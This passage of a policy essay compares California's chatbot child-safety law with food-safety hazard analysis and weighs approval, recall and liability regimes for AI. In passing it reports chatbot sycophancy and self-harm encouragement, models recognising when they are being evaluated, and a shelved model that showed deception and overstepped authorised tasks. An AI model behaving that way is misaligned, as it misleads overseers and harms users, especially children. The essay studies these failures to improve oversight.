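If the assessment showed an increase, the auditor would see the evidence before release. The Attorney General would receive a summary of the audit, possibly after the update went live, and parents could read the more general summary online. If the assessment showed no increase, no outsider might examine it until the next regular audit, up to two years later. At a company with less than $500 million in revenue, the law wouldn't require routine outside review of the assessment before 2032.

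### Comparison with the seven HACCP principles

| HACCP principle | Closest duty in Adam's Law | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Risk assessment before release | Written reasons for dismissing a hazard |
| Critical control points | Safeguards listed in the law, plus measures against the risks the company identifies | A duty to work out where in the system each control would work best |
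| Critical limits | Default limits on time: one hour a session and two hours a day | A limit on how often the chatbot may behave harmfully |
| Monitoring | None stated, though the crisis rules depend on noticing a child in danger | Regular checks that the safeguards are working |
| Corrective action | Crisis help for an individual child | A duty to patch or withdraw a faulty chatbot |
| Verification | Audits, and tests with children and parents every two years to see whether they can find and use the safety features | Audits of smaller companies before 2032, and routine government inspections |
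| Records | Documents on the assessment and safeguards, and conversations that indicate serious self-harm | A fixed period for which smaller companies must keep their assessments |

Adam's Law matches the juice rule most closely on hazard analysis and records. Its verification requirement is stricter in one way, because a large chatbot company must hire an outside auditor, while a juice maker can use its own trained staff. But the FDA also inspects juice plants, and no California agency has to inspect chatbot companies.

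The time limits are the only numerical limits on children's use of the chatbot. They are easy to measure, but a chatbot can encourage self-harm within an hour. The law sets no acceptable rate for that or any other harmful behaviour, so an auditor can check that a company tested its safeguards but has no legal threshold to compare the results with. Legislators would have struggled to choose one, because nobody has good evidence on how many bad replies a chatbot can give before children come to harm. The law could still have required each company to set its own acceptable rates in advance and explain them.

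The lack of a corrective action for the product itself is harder to justify. A chatbot company that knew its safeguards were failing could hardly call them reasonable, so it would probably have to act, but the law doesn't specify what it must do or set a deadline. Adam's Law doesn't require two measures that 42 state attorneys general had already urged AI companies to adopt in December 2025: recall procedures for chatbots whose dangerous flattery or delusions the companies couldn't stop, and notices to users who had been exposed.

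### How the bill changed

In 2025 California's legislators removed outside audits from SB 243, according to the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025). Newsom signed that bill but vetoed a stricter one, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children a chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour. He feared AB 1064 could amount to a ban on children using chatbots.

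In January 2026, OpenAI and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media merged their rival ballot proposals into one (Common Sense Media, 2026). Other child safety groups criticised the joint proposal, and its sponsors put it on hold. SB 1119 built on the joint proposal's framework, but legislators weakened several of the bill's checks between June and the final vote.

| Part of the bill | Version of 25 June 2026 | Signed law |
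|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every year | Before a new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Evidence in the assessment | Likelihood of harm, differences between age groups, data from actual use | Summary of test results and methods |
| Audits | Every year | By 2029, then every two years, with an extra one if a modification raises risk |
| Audit reports | Sent to the Attorney General, with data for researchers | Summary sent; full report only for cause |
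| Attorney General's yearly public report | Required | Dropped |
| Punitive damages | Available | Dropped |

Tying the assessment to updates made sense, because a company that substantially modifies its chatbot ten times a year must now assess it ten times instead of once. But legislators also removed the yearly assessment, so a company no longer has to re-examine an unchanged chatbot when complaints or new research reveal a danger. Juice makers, by contrast, must revalidate their plans every year as well as after relevant changes. Legislators widened this gap by dropping data from actual use, because complaints and chat logs can reveal hazards that the company didn't think to test for.

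Successive versions of the bill on CalMatters show two other late changes. One amendment created a duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of a covered harm to a minor, and a later one removed it. An intermediate version required the first assessments by 1 July 2027, but the signed law requires them only for chatbots that companies release or substantially modify on or after that date.

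### Who wanted what, and why

Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's main author, and its Assembly co-authors, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks, wanted to protect children before chatbots repeated the harms of social media. In the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*, Bauer-Kahan accused technology companies of putting profit ahead of children's safety, and Adam Raine's parents called the existing protections "vastly inadequate". The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4.

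OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom on 28 August to support the bill, including its audits and its requirement to address risks before release. The company said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT turn to it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity, and argued that the bill would protect them without cutting off access. O'Leary (2026) also defended memory in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, saying that it helps ChatGPT apply safeguards consistently and recognise worrying patterns. That may be true, but OpenAI found in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, so a company that turns memory on for 16-year-olds should have to show which effect is larger.

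OpenAI had opposed state AI laws a year earlier, according to Forlini, and it negotiated over this one along with Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* cites a Politico report that Altman tried to reach the governor in the week before the vote and that amendments made that Friday narrowed families' right to sue. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly. It is unclear whether OpenAI influenced the amendments.

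Other industry groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, although in April the California Chamber of Commerce (2026) called it an important step in the right direction. The Chamber's coalition considered yearly assessments of each product impractical and feared that companies would be less candid if they had to publish them. TechNet, another industry group, argued that outside audits were expensive, exposed confidential information and weren't necessarily better than strong internal checks. It also objected that fixed time limits pre-empted the risk assessment, which was supposed to fit safeguards to each product. American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, said the cost would fall disproportionately on small companies.

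The final law met several of these objections, most clearly by exempting smaller companies from audits until 2032. At least one weaker rule also had support outside industry. Oakland Privacy, a group that wanted the bill to protect adults as well, had suggested audits every two years.

Child safety groups disagreed about whether the bill went far enough. Common Sense Media supported it, as did Children Now and Encode, though the latter two urged legislators to strengthen it. An April analysis by the California Legislature listed the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego as an opponent. By July, the institute was offering its support if legislators borrowed from a stricter New York bill. The Assembly committee noted that several groups wanted a clear ban on simulated intimacy, affection or friendship with children, since a child can become dependent on a chatbot without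 any romance. The signed law requires companies to take reasonable measures against simulated romance and emotional reliance, but it lets a chatbot present itself as a child's friend.

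## Would a required hazard analysis before release help?

California will soon require companies to assess the risks of children's companion chatbots before releasing them. People who want a similar rule for other consumer AI have made three quite different proposals.

The mildest requirement is a hazard analysis that the company writes and keeps. Outsiders see it only if a lawsuit or investigation uncovers it, which is roughly how Adam's Law treats smaller companies. The juice rule is stricter because inspectors can demand the analysis, but a factory doesn't need permission before it sells juice. The strictest proposal is to require approval before release, as for drugs.

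A written hazard analysis might take a few days, while approval can take months or years. But only approval reliably stops a company from releasing a product it has misjudged, because an inspector checking the analysis may not arrive until people are already using the product.

### Approval and recall for companion bots

Proposals for a drug-style regulator of software predate ChatGPT. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued that companies should need a federal agency's approval before selling certain algorithms. In *Safe before sale* (2023), Stein and Dunlop examined how the FDA's methods could apply to large AI models. They later wrote about monitoring after sale.

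The law professor Gaia Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, applies the idea to companion bots, including general chatbots that people use for company. Some of these bots lack safeguards and have encouraged suicide. Many use flattery and human-like behaviour to keep people talking. They may also replace human relationships. This matters most for children, who learn social skills partly through arguments and embarrassment. In one survey Bernstein cites, a third of teenagers had used AI bots for friendship, emotional support or intimate relationships.

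US regulators treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for medical use. Bernstein would also regulate software that affects health even if its maker didn't intend it to. Before launch, a company would have to show that its bot stays within safeguards, doesn't encourage excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. A refusal wouldn't have to be final. The FDA answers over a third of drug applications with a letter listing deficiencies, and most companies that reapply eventually win approval.

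Approval does nothing about bots already on sale, so Bernstein considers recall the most urgent tool. A regulator could take a bot off the market until the company made it safe, or require a remote software fix like Waymo's. Companies would also have to report harms and patterns of use, such as how many hours people spend with a bot. The regulator would rarely need to order a recall, because companies usually recall products voluntarily when they know the regulator can force them to.

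A company that makes its chatbot less flattering may lose users to one that doesn't. The users who demanded GPT-4o back in August 2025 show that this pressure is real. A rule that binds every company would reduce the pressure.

The approval test itself is harder to defend. A company can check whether its bot gives out suicide methods, but it can't easily show before launch that the bot won't displace friendships over the next two years. Bernstein cites Phang and colleagues (2025) for the claim that heavy, long-term use makes people lonelier. Their trial lasted only 28 days, and nobody assigned participants to heavy use, so lonelier people may simply have used the chatbot more. If regulators demanded firm evidence on this point, they might approve no companion bots.

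Bernstein also argues that so-called bans on companion bots for children are really recalls, because a company could redesign its bot and bring it back. One example is the GUARD Act, a 2025 Senate bill that would keep minors away from bots that simulate human relationships. The comparison is only partly right, because a recall normally follows a finding that a particular product is unsafe, while the GUARD Act would cover a whole category and let a bot return only if it stopped simulating a relationship.

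### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress in early December 2026 that dealt with the most advanced AI models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who would evaluate models | What would happen before release |
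|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The government would have to approve the model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government staff working inside AI companies | The model would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block it |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | The model would face no binding federal safety standards, but the government could block it |

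Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But most of the act's measures would start only after 18 months.

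In May 2026, President Trump abandoned an executive order on safety reviews after complaints from Silicon Valley, even though the reviews would have been voluntary, as Darrell West of the Brookings Institution recounted in *AI Companion Bots as a Public Health Issue* (2026). But by December, Hashim and colleagues described the MONITOR Act's licensing scheme as a formal version of the administration's current approach.

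A separate bill would make recalls easier to carry out. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

Whether federal law should override state AI laws has also been disputed. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft that would have let the federal government block models and would have overridden state AI laws. Two days later, a coalition letter published by ARI (2026) urged senators to keep states free to go further and to require binding standards and independent evaluation.

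These proposals focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, so they might not catch a flattering chatbot. In April 2025, OpenAI already tested its most advanced models for dangerous abilities, but it had no release test for flattery. A toymaker like FoloToy doesn't develop frontier models. Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

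### Five premises, tested on the AI cases

The case for a required hazard analysis depends on five premises:

1. The company could have named the hazard before release.
2. The company had some way to control it.
3. A test could have shown whether the control worked well enough.
4. The company would have delayed the release if the product had failed.
5. The harm avoided would have outweighed the cost of the delay.

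The first three are mostly about the product, and they hold up well for faults that appear within a single conversation or journey.

| Case | Named in advance? | Controllable? | Measurable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Yes, OpenAI's own guidelines warned against it | Yes, by holding back the update | Yes, by comparing it with the previous version |
| Grok's sexualised pictures | Yes, similar tools already existed | Yes, by blocking edits or leaving out the feature | Mostly, though the law limits tests involving children |
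| Kumma's unsafe talk | Yes, OpenAI had warned about long conversations | Yes, by ending or restricting them | Yes, with scripted conversations of up to an hour |
| Waymo's school bus passings | Yes, the software already had rules for buses | Yes, by correcting the software | Yes, in simulation and on closed roads |
| Delusions or dependence after months of use | Partly | Partly | Not reliably before release |

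A company may be able to measure a fault without knowing what level of it is safe. It could still require each new version to do no worse than the last, which would probably have stopped the April update. But this rule allows any fault the old version already had, and small increases can add up if the company leaves some margin for error. Five updates that each make flattery 10% more common make it 61% more common in total (1.1^5 ≈ 1.61), so the company should compare every version with the same fixed baseline.

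The fourth premise is doubtful if a company is accountable only to itself. OpenAI released its update even though some testers felt something was off, and X rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. A legal requirement would help, because a company that recorded a failed test and released the product anyway would create evidence against itself. But the requirement would also give companies a reason to choose easier tests.

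The necessary delays look short in these cases. If X had built its block on edits that undress people before launching Grok's photo editor, users might have waited about two weeks longer, and Grok would have made far fewer sexualised pictures. OpenAI might have needed only a few more days to investigate its testers' doubts.

The tradeoff is different when the update makes a product safer. A two-week review of the GPT-5 update that improved answers to suicidal users would have kept those users on the worse model for two more weeks. A sensible rule therefore has to treat safety patches differently from new features.

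Slow harms are the main exception to the argument. A company could name emotional dependence as a hazard, but a simulated user can't become dependent, and a trial with real users would have to be long and large. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 1,000 over six months. A six-month trial with 1,000 people would have a 37% chance of including no such case (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37), and the company might have replaced the model before the trial ended. For these harms, a company could most usefully write down before release what it will look for afterwards and what level of harm would make it act.

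### Why an AI safeguard isn't pasteurisation

Juice makers can rely on pasteurisation to reduce known microbes by at least a known amount, in the factory as well as in the laboratory. AI companies have no filter or training method that gives a comparable guarantee about what a chatbot will say.

To show with 95% confidence that a chatbot fails less than once in 100,000 conversations, a company would need about 300,000 test conversations without a failure. A large company could automate that. The bigger obstacle is that the result would apply only to conversations like the ones in the test. Users keep inventing new kinds, and some deliberately look for a way past the safeguards.

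The effect of combining safeguards is also harder to predict. Suppose each of two filters misses one harmful request in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, one harmful request in 10,000 gets past both, but if half the requests that get past one filter also get past the other, one in 200 does. Two filters built from similar training data may well miss some of the same requests, so a company has to test them together.

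A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell test conversations from real ones. The best model scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. This ability makes a good test result less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that a model behaves better during a test. Volkswagen misled regulators in a similar way by programming diesel cars to run their full emissions controls only during laboratory tests.

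These are strong reasons not to treat a passed test as proof of safety, but weaker reasons to skip hazard analysis. Most food makers don't have a step as dependable as pasteurisation for every hazard, and American law also accepts controls such as cleaning and supplier checks. If a company finds it can't control a hazard, it can still limit who uses the product and what for.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) makes a similar argument about software. Training can make unsafe output less likely but can't rule it out, so designers should expect the model to fail and add other protections around it. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Dobbe suggests that Tesla could have either made Autopilot able to detect such lorries or restricted it to situations where missing one wouldn't be dangerous, which wouldn't have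 required a better model.

### A worked example: an image generator

Safety engineers already have a method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), for products without a single dependable control. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed it to look for hazards in how people, software and organisations control one another. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA for AI and tried it on three systems, including a typical text-to-image product.

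They began by listing what people could lose, such as creative freedom or a good reputation, and the hazards that could lead to those losses. One hazard was the product making an unsafe image, such as one with adult content.

Next they drew a diagram of who or what controlled each part of the product. One team set safety requirements and another built the product. A filter checked each written request, the model made the picture, and a second filter checked the result.

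They then asked how each control could become unsafe. STPA considers four possibilities, which for the threshold of the image filter might look like this:

| Problem with the control | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody applies it | The team never sets a threshold for this product and reuses an old one |
| It is wrong | The threshold lets too many sexual images through |
| It comes at the wrong time | An overworked safety team delivers it after launch |
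| It stops too soon | An engineer turns the filter off to fix a bug and forgets to restore it |

Finally, they worked out what might cause each problem and what would prevent it. In one scenario, the product team gets no information from the image filter and so can't see that its settings are wrong. The company could prevent this by sending the team a regular count of blocked images and of unsafe images that got through.

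Rismani and colleagues found 16 unsafe control actions in this part of the product. The lead researcher spent 10 to 12 hours on each of three parts, not counting the interviews and workshop beforehand. Their full analysis also identified the already well-known hazard of sexual images made without consent. A similar diagram of Grok would have had to show every way users reached its image tool, so the standalone app would have been harder to overlook when X restricted the public account.

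*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the same four questions to the development of the most advanced models and typically finds several unsafe versions of each control. Neither study shows that the method prevents harm. The method's results also depend on the analysts, who may leave out anything their employer would rather not discuss. Rismani and colleagues suggest comparing lists from several different analysts. An inspector could also compare analyses from competing companies.

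### How to avoid a new review for every patch

Bernstein argues that AI needs lifelong monitoring because it keeps learning from the data it receives. Most chatbots keep the same weights between updates, but companies update them so often that regulators face much the same problem. If every patch needed a new hazard analysis, companies would either patch more slowly or stop taking the analysis seriously.

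The FDA has dealt with this problem in medical AI, such as software that looks for tumours in scans. Congress gave it the power in 2022 to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make agreed changes without applying again. It works as follows:

1. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it expects to make, such as retraining the software on scans from a new type of machine.
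2. It sets out how it will make and test each change, including the data it will use and the results the new version must achieve.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes could affect one another.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.
5. When the manufacturer later makes one of those changes, it runs the agreed tests. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it, and it keeps a record.
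6. If the new version fails, or the manufacturer wants to make a significant change outside the plan, it can't rely on the plan and may need a new authorisation.

The third step directly addresses what went wrong in April 2025, when OpenAI combined changes that had looked good separately. A chatbot company could agree on a similar plan with a regulator, or write one for inspectors to check.

| Change to a chatbot | Example | What the company would do |
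|---|---|---|
| Emergency fix | Rolling back an update or disabling a feature | Release it at once, then test and record it |
| Planned change | Retraining the model on better answers | Run the agreed tests and release it if it passes |
| New kind of change | Extending memory or admitting children | Write a new hazard analysis first |

The plan would be harder to write for a chatbot than for tumour-detection software, which has one main task and whose results doctors can check. A chatbot has thousands of uses, so an update could pass every agreed test and still make the chatbot worse at something nobody had thought to test. The agreed tests would need to change as complaints revealed new faults.

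### What happened when releases depended on tests

China has required a form of approval since August 2023. Before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard, at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of at least 1,000 test questions must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

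China's internet regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so the approval requirement hadn't stopped companies from launching many products. The 5% limit on refusals is a good idea because a company can't pass the test with a chatbot that refuses everything. But the standard's list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", so a high score partly measures how well the chatbot censors politics. We can't tell from the scores or the number of registrations whether users came to less harm.

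A company can also hold back a model voluntarily, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited at most about six weeks longer for a new model.

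This is the best evidence for the fourth premise, and it also suggests that a failed test needn't be ruinous. But OpenAI chose the tests and the standard, and no law would have stopped it from lowering the standard. A company with less money or a stronger rival might have done so.

### The critics' case

Critics of approval have good arguments about cost. A large company can pay for lawyers and months of testing, while a start-up may run out of money before it gets a decision. Legislators can reduce this problem by asking less of small developers, as the original FRONTIER Act did, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But a small company can make a very dangerous companion app. A short written analysis is a better compromise than an exemption, since the STPA example took only days of work.

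Delay can also deprive people of something that helps them. Bernstein cites a study in which 3% of participants said that the companion bot Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. The participants had chosen to use Replika and reported the effect themselves, so the study doesn't prove that the bot saved lives. Regulators still have reason to count what users would lose from a delay. They may become too cautious because people notice when an approved product hurts someone but rarely notice when a useful one arrives late.

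A required analysis may become a formality. The Boar's Head plant had a HACCP plan and inspectors on site, but ten people still died. Companies could buy a standard document from a consultant and put their own name on it. A regulator could make this harder by requiring each analysis to include test results and specific predictions that an inspector can compare with later complaints.

Approval raises a further problem for chatbots because they produce language. A government that licenses chatbots can refuse one because of its political output, as China's rules illustrate. Bernstein expects American regulation to survive a free speech challenge, because it would target design features such as flattery and because courts have so far declined to treat companion bots' output as protected speech. The only case cited for the second reason is a ruling by one federal trial court, so the question remains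 open. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. A duty to write an analysis and show it to an inspector would probably be easier to defend.

### Liability instead of permission

Legislators could instead let companies release what they like and hold them strictly liable for harm from defective products, even if the companies were careful. New Jersey's bill A5607 takes this approach to AI. The SAFE AI Act would combine government testing with strict liability for developers whose models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

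The European Union is about to try strict liability on a large scale. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software and AI. People can claim for medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. A company can be liable for a defect that its update introduces, or for failing to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. If a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, a court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to prove otherwise.

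One large advantage of liability over a hazard analysis is that nobody has to foresee the hazard or agree on a safe limit. Liability also lets the company that knows most about the product decide how much to spend on safety, and it doesn't delay harmless products.

But a company will spend enough on prevention only if it expects to pay for most of the harm it causes. Suppose a fault would injure 100 people at a cost of $1 million each, and only ten of them would sue and win. The company would expect to pay $10 million, so it would have no financial reason to spend $20 million to prevent $100 million of harm. Many users would never connect an injury with a chatbot, and those who did would struggle to prove the chatbot caused it. A small app maker could go bankrupt before paying anyone. Liability would do even less to prevent the ordinary flattery in the April update, which reached many people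 but left most of them with no injury to sue over.

Lawsuits and hazard analyses can also support each other. Under the EU directive, courts must presume a product defective if it violates mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered. If those rules required a hazard analysis, a company that skipped it could find it much harder to defend itself. A completed analysis could help show that the company took the hazard seriously, although that alone wouldn't be a defence under strict liability.
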